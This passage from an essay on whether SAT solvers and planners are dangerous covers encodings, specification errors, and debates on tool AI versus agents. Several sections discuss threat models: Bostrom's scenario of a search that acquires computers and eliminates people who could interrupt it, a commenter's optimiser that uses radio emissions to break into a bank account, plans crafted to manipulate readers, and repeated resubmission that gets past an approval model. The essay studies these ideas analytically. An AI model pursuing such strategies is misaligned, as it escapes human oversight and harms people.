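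The other example is an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission held in 2016 and 2017 to move radio spectrum from television to mobile internet. It raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters that gave up their licences. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. *Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking* describes the solver that checked whether they could.

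The auction offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered it step by step. Before each reduction, the solver had to check whether the station could still have a channel if it refused the lower price. If it could, the price fell and the station could accept it or stay on the air; otherwise, the price froze. A single auction could require tens of thousands of these checks, one after another, with about a minute for each.

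The simple encoding had one variable for each station-channel pair, clauses giving each station a channel, and clauses forbidding pairs of assignments that would interfere. With all the stations included, it had 73,187 variables and 2,917,866 clauses. The solver's developers tested it on 10,000 problems from simulated auctions, excluding the easy ones in which the new station fitted in without moving any other.

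| Solver | Solved within a minute |
|---|---|
| Best of 20 existing SAT solvers | 79.96% |
| All 20 running in parallel | 81.58% |
| The auction's own solver, SATFC | 96.03% |

SATFC achieved this by giving up some generality. It ran eight search procedures in parallel, which another program had selected and tuned by testing settings for 191 parameters on simulated auctions. Each problem added one station to a set that already fitted, so SATFC could keep most of the old channels and assign channels only to the new station and its neighbours. It could also look up earlier answers, because if a set of stations fits, so does every subset of it.

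In simulations of the national auction, a standard solver called PicoSAT solved 99.77% of all the checks, including the easy ones, and SATFC solved 99.90%, but the auctions with PicoSAT cost $987 million more on average.

Neither use depends on solving every formula in time, because the designers decided in advance which error to accept when the solver timed out. In the auction, a timeout was treated as "no room" and the price was frozen, so the government might pay too much but no station would lose its channel. When a check of a storage policy times out, Amazon treats the data as open to the public and blocks access, which may lock out a legitimate user but keeps the data protected.

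### Where the knowledge comes from

SATFC was good at assigning television channels because people had built facts about those channels into it. An ordinary SAT solver works only with numbered variables and has no such facts built in.

Knowledge of a subject can also go into the encoding. Martins and Lynce (2008), in *Effective CNF Encodings for the Towers of Hanoi*, looked at a well-known set of test formulas for the puzzle with four to six discs. The longest solution has only 63 moves, but the formulas were hard for most solvers. With their new encoding, the same problems could be solved by propagation alone, without guessing.

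In 1994, Bylander speculated that research on general planning would turn into research on many special kinds of problem and on ways to encode them for a general planner, much as people use one programming language to write specialised algorithms. The comparison is a good one because a programming language is also universal, and using it to write tax software does not make tax law part of the language.

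### The Sudoku argument

If NP-completeness made a solver dangerous, a Sudoku solver would be dangerous too. The newspaper puzzle has a fixed size, so NP-completeness applies only to the general version, which has a grid of *k*² by *k*² squares divided into boxes of *k* by *k*. The newspaper puzzle is the case where *k* is 3. Yato and Seta (2003) proved in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles* that the general version, which they call Number Place, is NP-complete.

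They proved a stronger property, ASP-completeness (ASP stands for "another solution problem"). The definition in *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) requires every search problem in NP to have an efficient translation into the puzzle that matches the solutions one to one, with a quick way of converting them. The parcel formula at horizon 3 has exactly one solution, so it would become a Sudoku with exactly one solution, as a proper Sudoku should have, and a program could read the robot's three actions off the completed grid.

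A fast solver for Sudokus of every size would therefore be as universal as a fast SAT solver. This does not show that a SAT solver is harmless, even though a Sudoku program seems to be.

That conclusion goes too far. Sudoku seems harmless because people think of newspaper puzzles, and a program that fills in 81 squares may be hopeless on the huge grid needed to represent a chip or a delivery schedule. A program that solved every such grid quickly would be extraordinary, and anyone who feared a fast SAT solver would have just as much reason to fear it. The argument does refute the simpler inference that a program is dangerous because the problem it solves is NP-complete. A Sudoku program, like a SAT solver, is useful for planning only if someone translates the planning problem into the form it accepts and it can solve the result in time.

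### Is a SAT solver a general-purpose search process?

People who worry about advanced AI often mean a different kind of generality. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It should handle a wide variety of problems, ideally in a realistic environment, but it doesn't have to solve every problem, which he notes would be NP-hard. Its key feature is that it is retargetable, meaning that it can be given a different goal and will return a different plan.

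A SAT-based planner is retargetable in this way. To have the parcel robot finish in room A, the user changes the goal in the description, the compiler changes a clause, and the planner finds a new plan with the same solver. But the solver never handles goals or plans, so the definition fits the whole planner better than the solver alone. In a comment on the post, TurnTrout suggests calling the process "general-purpose planning", which would make this difference clearer.

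Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, thinks the definition is too broad because it seems to include the standard matrix calculation that fits a line to data, which computes the answer directly without evaluating alternatives. He would reserve "search" for processes that evaluate proposals. A SAT solver meets this stricter definition, since it tries out values and withdraws those that lead to a conflict.

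johnswentworth also argues that an efficient search needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look, and that a general one needs some general way of getting them. One way is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide in the real maze. Many heuristic planners do something similar by pretending that actions never make a fact false. Bylander's results help to explain why this works: if the preconditions also require only that certain facts be true, it takes polynomial time to decide whether a plan exists. An ordinary SAT solver does not simplify the problem in this way, and takes its guidance mostly from conflicts.

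He adds that good heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan either a shopping trip or a holiday. Learned clauses can have the same property. The solver learned that the robot could not put the parcel down in room B in step 2 from the starting situation and the rules for actions, without using the goal. The clause would therefore remain true for any other goal with the same start, but a solver that starts afresh on each formula discards it.

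By this definition, a SAT-based planner performs general-purpose search within whatever domain someone has encoded. But johnswentworth treats search as only one part of general problem-solving, which also includes gathering information, building and updating a model of the world, carrying out the plan and noticing when it needs to change. A SAT solver does none of these other things. Its model of the world is the encoding, and it cannot check whether the encoding is true.

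## What an encoding leaves out and what that prevents

A SAT solver's solution cannot include anything that the formula has no variables for. This is the main reason to think the safety lies in the encoding. But when an encoder leaves something out, the solver cannot use it to reach the goal, and the formula cannot rule out plans in which it might cause trouble, so an omission can make a plan safer or more dangerous.

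### A river without a bridge

Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six get across? John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, discusses this old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his paper *Circumscription* (1980).

The usual AI encoding of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle describes each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and should end at 000. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 such triples, and in 20 of them nobody gets eaten. The boat can carry five different loads in either direction, which makes ten actions. McCarthy gives a solution with 11 crossings, and a SAT-based planner would find one at horizon 11.

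McCarthy then imagines posing the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having some of the party hang on to the outside of the boat. On hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

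A SAT solver working with the three numbers could never produce any of this, because the encoding omits the bridge and the helicopter, which are ways to reach the goal, and the leak and the sea monster, which are ways for the plan to fail. The solver will therefore never return a plan that uses a helicopter, but it will also return the same 11 crossings when the boat has a hole in it.

McCarthy wanted a program to get from the English wording to the three numbers on its own, as people do; he was not worried about dangerous plans. He pointed out that ordinary logic does not justify that step. He thought it would be cheating to add every exclusion to the puzzle's text, and that the only way to do so without gaps might amount to describing the three-number encoding in English. He proposed circumscription, which lets a program conjecture that the only relevant objects are those whose existence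 follows from the text and common sense. If someone then mentions a bridge a mile upstream, the program can no longer conclude that there is no bridge, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

Readers of a river-crossing puzzle accept by convention that it mentions everything relevant. Someone at a real river can only guess that they know everything relevant. McCarthy therefore calls circumscription, the rule of assuming that nothing matters beyond what the stated facts require, "a rule of conjecture" when it is applied to real life. He adds that a program could carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it. With a SAT solver, the person who wrote the encoding has already made the conjecture, and the solver searches as if it were true.

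### Facts and actions

The narrowness of an encoding consists of several limits, and each protects against something different.

An encoding limits which facts a solver can take into account. To plan a deception, for example, a planner needs some way to represent what its victim believes. In the debate over Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, one participant remarked that Google Maps does not manipulate you because it does not see you. A route planner may have variables for roads, distances and traffic, but if it has none for the user's reactions, it cannot choose a route for its effect on the user. Even a much faster solver would have this limit unless its encoding were broadened to include those reactions.

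If an encoding leaves people out, the solver can't produce plans that work by influencing them, but it can still produce plans that hurt them by accident. For example, a route planner with no children in its model might send hundreds of cars down a quiet street where children play.

The solver can plan only with the actions listed in the encoding. The parcel robot has six actions, and no combination of them amounts to breaking a window or sending an email. But in the encoding, an action is only a name with preconditions and effects. The clauses for goAB state that the robot starts in room A and ends in room B. Its motor controller determines how it crosses the floor, and it could run over someone's foot without violating any clause.

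Harmless actions can also combine into a plan that nobody expected. Suppose the author adds the doorway as a third place where the robot may put parcels down. A plan for rearranging several parcels might then leave one there for a while, even if the doorway is also the fire exit. The author approved of putting parcels down and of using the doorway, but never thought about the two together. The author also could not inspect every combination, because six actions over ten steps already give about 60 million sequences, though many of them violate a precondition.

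### Horizon and goal

The formula has no variables for anything after its last time point, so the solver cannot choose an action for its effects beyond that point. One common fear about advanced AI is that it would gather money, computers or influence for use in the distant future, and a three-step formula cannot express such a strategy.

The consequences of a plan can continue past the horizon. If the robot runs out of power after the last step and blocks a corridor all night, the plan still satisfies every clause. A short horizon can make this more likely, because within three steps the robot never needs the charge it has used up. And because a step has no fixed length, three steps can cover ten years if an author writes "build a factory" as a single action.

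The goal is a condition on the final time point, and the search ends once the SAT solver finds an assignment that satisfies it. The solver does not then look for a plan that delivers a second parcel, or one that makes the first delivery more certain. A system with an open-ended goal, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, has no such stopping point.

But the goal restricts only what it mentions, and parcelB@3 is true of a crushed parcel as well as an intact one. A narrow goal is also weak protection when the facts and actions available to the system are broad. In the same debate about tools, another participant imagined telling a super-intelligent car to drive to Albany as fast as possible, and the car sending manipulative emails to other drivers to keep them at home. The goal is modest and the car would reach it within hours, but the car can send emails and its model includes how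 people respond to them.

### The assumption that nothing else matters

An encoding also rests on an assumption that nothing outside it matters. In the parcel problem, this takes several forms:

- There are no objects except those on the list. Logicians call this the domain closure assumption.
- Any fact that the author does not list as true at the start is false.
- An action succeeds whenever its listed preconditions hold.
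- Only the listed actions can change a fact.

The explanatory frame axioms state the last of these outright, although in a real building a colleague might carry the parcel over.

These assumptions keep the solver from producing a plan that relies on a stranger's help, sends the robot to look for more information, or prepares for interference. The third assumption is especially hard to make true because nobody can list everything that might stop an action from working. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, and McCarthy's leaking boat is an example.

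Some planners relax part of this. *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025) drops the domain closure assumption because in some practical problems actions change the set of objects. Its method works out the concrete actions during the search instead of listing them beforehand. It still requires a finite set of initial facts and a limit on the plan's length, and whoever writes the encoding still has to describe the possible kinds of action. A new object can appear only if one of those actions introduces it, so this planner would not find McCarthy's bridge either.

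### A circuit that became a radio

A search that tests its candidates in the physical world can go beyond what its designers represented. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which this happened.

Layzell wanted to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency, without the capacitor that engineers usually use to set the frequency. He used a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that a computer could set to connect them in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm generated switch settings, measured each circuit's output, and recombined the settings that scored best. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Because randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, Layzell also had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the process started.

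Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which the copper tracks on the circuit board picked up as an aerial would. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a high score. The algorithm had no representation of aerials, radio waves or other computers.

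Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used the instrument as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

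Popular accounts have embellished the story. Bird and Layzell found weak signals with a rapidly fluctuating frequency, but How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a reliable sine wave. The experiment also used no simulation, though the article describes it as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation". The absence of a simulation is central to Bird and Layzell's argument. They write that in a simulation, the experimenter has to specify in advance how the environment can affect each sensor. A simulated circuit could have received radio signals only if someone had programmed them into the simulation.

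Bird and Layzell give three conditions for a device to develop a new sense in this way: it must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of influence. They know of only one earlier device that met all three. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron solution, where electric current made metal threads grow. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads had grown into an "ear" that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask had not specified the ear's form.

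Most attempts to evolve sensors for robots are much closer to an encoding. According to *Metasensor* (2024), they often amount to choosing a combination of sensors from a library the designer supplied. This narrowness excludes useful surprises along with harmful ones. *Metasensor* also notes that robots whose sensors cannot change fit their environment less well and are less robust than living organisms.

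A SAT solver does not meet Bird and Layzell's conditions. It runs on a physical computer, but it tests only whether a candidate makes the clauses true, and the clauses that contain a variable fix that variable's function. A radio signal in the room makes no difference unless it causes a hardware fault. This protection would disappear if someone ran each of the solver's plans on a real robot, measured the results and kept the plans that scored best. The solver would be unchanged, but the selection would now depend on physical effects that no clause describes.

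### When clauses are missing

The encoding restricts the solver to what the encoder wrote, which may differ from what the encoder meant.

Suppose the encoding of the parcel problem omits the frame axioms. The formula is then satisfiable at horizon 1, where it should have no solution. It has 24 satisfying assignments, and in 16 of them the robot does nothing. The parcel is on the floor of room A at time 0 and on the floor of room B at time 1. In some of these assignments, it is also still in room A and in the robot's grip.

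Omitting a single axiom can allow false solutions. Without the axiom that restricts when parcelB can become true, the robot can stand still while a second copy of the parcel appears in room B. Kautz and Selman called such solutions anomalous models. A missing precondition can also produce them. If the encoding omits the requirement that the robot be holding the parcel to put it down in room B, the solver can find a false plan at horizon 2, in which the robot goes to room B empty-handed and puts down a parcel that is still lying in room A.

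Some encodings avoid one of these errors or make it less likely to matter. *Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (Singh, Ramirez and colleagues, 2023) presents a constraint-programming encoding that needs no frame axioms because, like LiSAT, it has no variables for the situation between steps and so nothing to carry forward. Redundant clauses can also help. If the compiler adds invariants that prevent the parcel from being in two places at once, counting the robot's grip as a place, the formula has no solution before horizon 3, even without the axiom for parcelB becoming true.

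Such errors are often easy to spot because the robot stands still and no parcel arrives, but an omission is more dangerous if the resulting plan looks sensible.

### A person in the doorway

Suppose someone is standing in the doorway between the two rooms. The parcel formula has no variable for this person, so its only solution is still the three-step plan.

The author could add a fact called *blocked* that is true at the start. On its own, this changes nothing, because no action depends on it. If going through also requires a free doorway, no plan exists, as with the closed door that no action could open. So the author adds two actions that clear the doorway: asking the person to step aside and pushing them aside.

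There are now four shortest plans, each with four steps. The robot can clear the doorway before or after picking up the parcel, and it can do so by asking or by pushing, so two of the plans involve pushing someone. Most people would reject those two without needing a rule, but the formula doesn't rank them below the others. Which plan the solver returns may depend on details such as the order in which it tries the variables.

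An optimising solver can make the problem worse. In MaxSAT, an extension of SAT, the encoder gives weights to optional clauses, and the solver looks for an assignment that maximises the total weight of the satisfied clauses. The encoder might use these weights to favour quick plans. If asking takes ten seconds and pushing takes two, the best plan always involves pushing, whereas an ordinary SAT solver might have returned a polite plan. Optimising for speed favours anything that saves time, however harmful, unless the encoding excludes or penalises it.

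The author can fix this case by deleting the push action or giving it a heavy penalty, but only because the author thought of pushing. If the encoding had a single action called "clear the doorway", the program that controls the robot's arms would determine whether the robot asks or pushes.

### How often specifications are wrong

The best measurements of such mistakes come from hardware verification. Engineers write a specification, which is a formula that describes what a design should do. A program called a model checker then tests whether the formula holds in every possible run of the design. Some model checkers use SAT solvers, and others use different search methods.

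A specification can pass for a bad reason. For example, "every request is eventually acknowledged" is true of a design in which no request ever occurs. Engineers say that such a specification passes vacuously, meaning that one could replace some part of it with anything without changing the result.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research lab in Haifa reported in 1997 that 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the description of the inputs the design will receive).

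Purandare and Somenzi developed a more thorough check in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002). Their program replaces each smallest part of a specification, one at a time, with "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy. If the harder version still passes, the replaced part contributed nothing. They ran the program on 588 specifications for 88 designs.

| Result | Number |
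|---|---|
| Specifications tested | 588 |
| Passed | 470 |
| Passed vacuously in at least one part | 100 |
| Designs with a vacuous pass | 35 of 88 |

About one in five of the passing specifications passed vacuously. Beer and colleagues' original method, which applies only to certain kinds of formula, found vacuous passes in 34 specifications from the same collection.

One design was a multiplier circuit, with a specification stating that if the circuit starts with two valid inputs, its output is also valid. The program tried 24 replacements in this formula, and 20 of the stricter versions passed. Purandare and Somenzi investigated and found that the description of the environment never set one of the inputs, and that an overflow could make part of the result wrong. The older method had reported no problems with this design.

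These figures are not error rates. In one of Purandare and Somenzi's examples, the vacuous pass showed only that a correct specification could be shorter. Vacuity checks also cannot find a requirement that everybody forgot, because they examine only written specifications. Purandare and Somenzi mention another approach, coverage, which makes small changes to the design and looks for those that no specification detects. This can reveal behaviour that nobody specified.

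The same mistake is easy to make in planning. Suppose the author adds a rule that the robot must never enter room B while a person is there, but lists nobody in room B at the start and describes no way for anyone to get in. In the encoding, room B then never contains a person, so the rule excludes no plans. Someone reading the description might still be reassured by the safety rule.

Errors in a description are also harder to detect in planning than in model checking. A model checker compares a specification with a separate design, so a mismatch can expose an error in either. *A framework for inherent vacuity* argues that checking specifications is even more important when engineers develop a system from the specification alone, because there is no design to compare it with. A planner is in a similar position, since it has only the author's description. The rates above come from specifications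 written by people. Language models that write encodings also make errors.

### Narrow encodings with a harmful purpose

An encoding can be narrow and free of errors but still harmful, because the person who wrote it wants to do harm. In code-breaking, for example, the variables stand for the digits of a secret key, and the clauses describe how the cipher works and what a known message looks like after encryption. A satisfying assignment then gives a key that fits.

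This encoding contains no people and no actions in the world. Its horizon is the few steps of the cipher, and its goal is as limited as a Sudoku's. These limits don't protect the owner of the key, because the damage comes from what the code-breaker does with the answer. The cipher's designer might write an identical formula to test whether the cipher is strong enough. Limits on facts, actions, horizon and goal protect against plans that the encoder did not intend, but not against harm that the encoder intends.

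### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) makes a general argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow tasks can remain safe even with very powerful optimisation, disputing the common assumption that more optimisation means more danger. He expects advanced AI to consist largely of services that perform particular tasks.

His argument starts from engineering, where optimising a system for one task makes it worse at others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. If the optimisation also penalises resource use, it will remove abilities that the task does not need. The spectrum auction solver fits this pattern, since its developers made it faster by tuning it to television channels.

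Drexler argues that if a task is limited in space, time and scope, effects that are far away or far in the future add nothing to the score, so the system does not aim at them. If the score also penalises resource use and unintended effects on people, stronger optimisation will actively reduce those side effects. He adds that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, however intelligent it is, which generalises the remark about Google Maps.

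Much of this is convincing, and it explains why a faster solver is not automatically more dangerous. Even the most powerful solver would return the same three actions for the parcel formula. But the evolved radio shows that limiting a task does not necessarily limit the means a search uses to complete it. Layzell's task had a fixed target, ten transistors and a two-millisecond measurement, yet the search still used computers elsewhere in the room. Drexler's point about costs would not have prevented this, because receiving a signal scored well and used few resources.

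A more serious objection to penalising unintended effects is that a system can count an effect against a plan only if something in it represents that effect. To penalise pushing the person in the doorway, someone has to include the person, the push and the harm. Otherwise, even with a bounded goal, the system gives no weight to harm outside the task, and an optimiser will choose a plan that saves a second however much of that harm it causes.

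Drexler proposes training models to predict human approval from large collections of opinions and reactions. Ideally, these models would have general knowledge of the world and could reason about causes, effects and how people might react. They might well predict disapproval of the push. But the whole system would then contain a detailed model of people, which Google Maps lacks. If the planner searched for plans that the approval model scores highly, it might find some that score well without being good.

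Drexler can reply that the model of approval and the planner should be separate components. He suggests using such models to support human oversight, flag possible problems and restrict what other systems do. The separation is useful because a planner without access to the approval model cannot plan around it. But it weakens if the operators respond to every rejection by asking for another plan until one passes. The repeated attempts are then a search for a plan the approval model will accept, even though neither component performs that search alone.

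The argument is therefore strongest for tasks such as proving theorems or designing a circuit in simulation, where the work itself has few effects on anyone. Drexler himself says that systems able to act flexibly in the physical world or the world of human information bring special risks, and he accepts that bad actors could use strong optimisation for their own ends.

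## Whether a solver that plans with a model of the world is an agent

An encoding's author chooses how narrow it is, and could include people, money and computers as well as parcels. If someone gave such a formula to an extremely powerful SAT solver, the solver might remain a calculating program, or it might become an agent in Karnofsky's sense, a system that carries out the best action it finds. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because they use "optimiser" to mean two different things.

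### Two kinds of optimiser

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimiser can be a system that solves a formally stated optimisation problem, such as a SAT solver, which is one of Skalse's examples. It can also be a system that reliably pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. Skalse calls these "optimizer_1" and "optimizer_2", but "computational optimiser" and "environmental optimiser" are easier to remember.

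One reader doubted that a SAT solver optimises anything, since it has no obvious score to improve. Skalse replied that many solvers try to satisfy as many clauses as possible. This is roughly true of Walksat but less true of solvers that guess and backtrack. The argument doesn't depend on whether a solver improves a score, so "computational optimiser" can cover any program that solves a formally stated search problem.

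Skalse gives two examples to show that a system can be either kind of optimiser without being the other. One is a linear program solver, which finds the numbers that maximise a sum such as 3x + 2y within limits such as x + y ≤ 4. If someone connected the solver to an environment in which a program can take actions, there would be no reason to expect its output to push that environment in any particular direction, unless they made the connection in an especially creative way. The same is true of a SAT solver. If someone wired the parcel robot to the meeting formula, so that "Boris comes" started one motor and "Clara comes" another, the robot would move, but not towards any goal.

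The other example is a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. It keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. The parcel robot has six situations (it is in one of two rooms, and the parcel is in A, in B or in its grip) and six actions, so its table has 36 numbers. At first it acts at random, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it delivers the parcel. After each action, it moves the number for that situation and action towards the reward plus a fraction, say 0.9, of the highest number for the new situation. The number for putting the parcel down in B therefore approaches 1, the one for carrying it there approaches 0.9, and the one for picking it up approaches 0.81. The robot can then deliver the parcel by always choosing the action with the highest number for its current situation.

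This learner reliably changes its environment, but Skalse says it runs no internal optimisation algorithm. The program never looks ahead or compares plans, though one could call picking the largest of six numbers a small search. It would deliver the parcel just as reliably if someone replaced the table with a fixed list of what to do in each situation.

### Bostrom's argument about powerful search

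Skalse's main target is a passage about tool AI in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asks whether a program with general intelligence could remain as passive as a spreadsheet. In traditional programming, he notes, the programmer has to understand a task well enough to spell out the steps of the solution. With more advanced AI, the programmer could write only a formal test for success and let the program search for something that passes. Anyone who gives a formula to a SAT solver already does this. Bostrom grants that such software poses no existential risk today, and expects danger only when the search becomes extremely powerful and general.

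He then describes two ways things could go wrong. The search might find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended. This could happen even with an oracle, a system that only answers questions, because the user might follow its plan and cause the disaster. Skalse does not dispute this part, which doesn't require the program to act.

The passage by Bostrom that Skalse criticises concerns what the program does while it searches. A sophisticated program might first plan the search, deciding which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. While looking for a plan likely to produce a solution in time, it might find one that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom writes that if the program then carries out this plan, the result may be an existential catastrophe.

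Skalse objects that the argument begins with a strong computational optimiser and ends with an environmental one, without explaining how the first became the second. He doesn't rule this out, but says he has seen no good argument for it and can't think of one.

Bostrom gives part of the explanation in the surrounding pages of his book. He says a machine would probably need to represent the world about as richly as a normal adult does to come up with such a plan. Extra computing power alone can't make up for the weaknesses of known algorithms, he adds, because the number of possible plans grows too quickly. So he isn't predicting that a faster SAT solver would start buying computers. But he doesn't explain why a program that chooses between ways of searching would have "buy computers" among its options, or why choosing that option would result in a purchase.

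SAT solvers already manage their own search to some extent, for example when they restart or delete learned clauses. But these operations only change the solver's own memory, so better rules for them would make the solver faster but would not let it order hardware.

A commenter on Skalse's post described an optimiser to which Bostrom's worry would apply. It looks for whichever program will produce the answer soonest, and runs it. That program might send current through the computer to make it give off radio waves, use them to reach a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account, order better hardware and finish the calculation on that. As a remedy, the commenter suggested ranking programs by a fixed formula that estimates their speed instead of by how soon the answer would really arrive. Layzell's evolved radio depended on the same difference, since his algorithm scored circuits by what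 they did in a real laboratory.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if a solver has options that affect the world outside the computer and takes those effects into account when scoring them. An ordinary SAT solver does neither, however fast it is.

### Why an oracle might need goals

Skalse also suspects, though with less confidence, that parts of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) confuse the two kinds of optimiser. Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky criticised, was responding to people who proposed building a superintelligence that would only answer questions and thought it wouldn't need goals.

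Yudkowsky replies that an AI that only answers questions would still need goals to decide how to think. It would have to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its sensory data, pick the right answer out of all possible answers and improve its own code. He compares it to a person who is asked the time and says "7:30". This doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the person had bought a watch and turned their head to look at it, a skill they learned as an infant. Yudkowsky measures the strength of an optimisation process by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities, and thinks a strong one is dangerous to be near, even if it only "wants to answer questions".

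By this measure, a SAT solver can be very strong, since it finds the parcel formula's only solution among billions of assignments after a couple of guesses. But the size of the target doesn't show whether a system is selecting from a set of assignments, as the solver does, or from possible futures, as the optimisation that Yudkowsky fears does.

Yudkowsky's oracle does work that a SAT solver leaves to people. For a SAT solver, the person who writes the encoding learns about the world and decides what is relevant, and programmers improve the solver's code. A system that did all this for itself would have to act, because learning about the world can mean moving a camera, running an experiment or asking someone a question. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for such a system than for a solver that receives a finished formula. He argues that making a superintelligent oracle do nothing except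 answer questions, in the way its programmers meant, would be a difficult safety problem in its own right, though he doesn't claim that such an oracle is impossible.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, starts from Yudkowsky's measure and asks what kind of possibilities an optimiser chooses from. A selection process can try one option, see how good it is and try another, and only its final output matters. Walksat works like this, since it can undo any flip. A controller gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't return to the start to test a different path, so every decision along the way counts.

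In a comment on Skalse's post, Demski says he thinks this is the same distinction as Skalse's. The two are close but differ in some cases. Demski counts evolution as selection, although it takes place entirely in the physical world and has transformed it. Layzell's experiment was also selection, and it used physical circuits.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many continuations it never plays. Demski says putting a search inside a controller is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. The search finds only what scores well in the program's model of its environment, but the controller has to work in the environment itself. If the encoding omitted a locked door, the door would stop the parcel robot but wouldn't affect the search.

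A good search also has a small controller inside it. Each time a solver chooses which variable to try, it uses processor time that it can't get back, so the rule for choosing has to work well the first time. Demski describes the controller's aim as hitting the search's target quickly. This is the harmless version of what Bostrom described, since the controller inside a SAT solver steers only the search.

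Demski ends by admitting he is still somewhat confused, and considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. A SAT-based robot fits this suggestion, because we can judge it by how well it solves its formula or by how well it delivers parcels.

### The world as a formula

Skalse allowed that someone might connect a solver to an environment in an especially creative way. In the discussion below his post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising it for a newsletter, described how someone could encode the dynamics of the world as a SAT formula and ask a super-powerful solver for the actions that would accomplish some goal. Shah thought this would look like an environmental optimiser. He suggested that the two kinds of optimiser differ in whether they have knowledge about their environment.

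Knowledge is a poor test of agency, though. A weather model contains much knowledge about the atmosphere but doesn't steer the weather. The reinforcement learner with its table of 36 numbers steers its environment very reliably but has no model of rooms or parcels. As another commenter noted, such an algorithm may have stumbled on a strategy that works.

Shah's example is harder to dismiss than his test. One of several replies to it was that a SAT solver could be arbitrarily good at solving formulas, even ones that describe our world, without acting on the world. A solver that tries every assignment one by one on an unlimited computer would handle the world formula the same way as the meeting formula. It would set the values, check the clauses and move on to the next assignment.

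The commenter who used brute-force search as an example added an exception for optimisation problems in which evaluating a candidate means running it, because the candidate might itself be an environmental optimiser. In SAT, evaluating a candidate means checking clauses, so the candidate is never run. Cook's construction can encode the run of a dangerous program as a formula, but a satisfying assignment is only a record of that run, and checking it doesn't send commands to anything.

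This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the solver itself would become an agent. But Shah's example seems to assume that something carries out the actions the solver finds. When a commenter asked whether he would classify the system the same way if it found plans but didn't execute them, Shah said it then felt more like a computational optimiser. A solver that also acted in the world felt to him like both kinds at once.

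A person who receives a plan may still carry it out. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the AI is the most useful resource its owner has. This result could be a side effect of a complicated plan that doesn't state it openly.

For a SAT solver to produce a plan that turns it into an agent, the formula would have to represent the solver's own abilities and include actions such as connecting it to a network. The plan would also have to provide for something to write new formulas as the world changed. The argument that a tool could become an agent in this way assumes that the tool is intelligent by itself. A bare SAT solver would gain little from becoming an agent, because it can plan only with what is in the formula.

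The meaning of the action variables also matters. If they stand for steps that the user would carry out, nothing in the search favors plans that sound attractive. *Tools versus agents* gives the hypothetical example of a tool AI whose plan begins with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, which would alarm anyone who read it. But an encoder could let the variables stand for words on a screen and include clauses about how the reader reacts to them. A satisfying assignment would then be a message that gets the reader to do something, so the solver would be searching for ways to manipulate the reader even though its only output was text.

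### Who writes the description

Another reply to Shah's example is that writing the formula would be most of the work. This came up in a public question session that ended a series of debates on AI alignment from late 2021, the last of them between Shah and Yudkowsky. A questioner hoped that a powerful theorem prover could safely solve part of the alignment problem, since searching for a proof needn't involve any facts about people or the universe.

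One answer described an optimiser as a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. A perfect optimiser of this kind is easy to define: it is the function that returns the action with the best outcome. But the definition is of little use without the description, which raises four difficulties:

- Nobody knows the exact laws of the universe.
- A usable description would have to be much coarser than those laws. (A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, while the full formula for the US spectrum auction had 73,187 variables.)
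- Even with a good description, it is hard to calculate what follows from an action.
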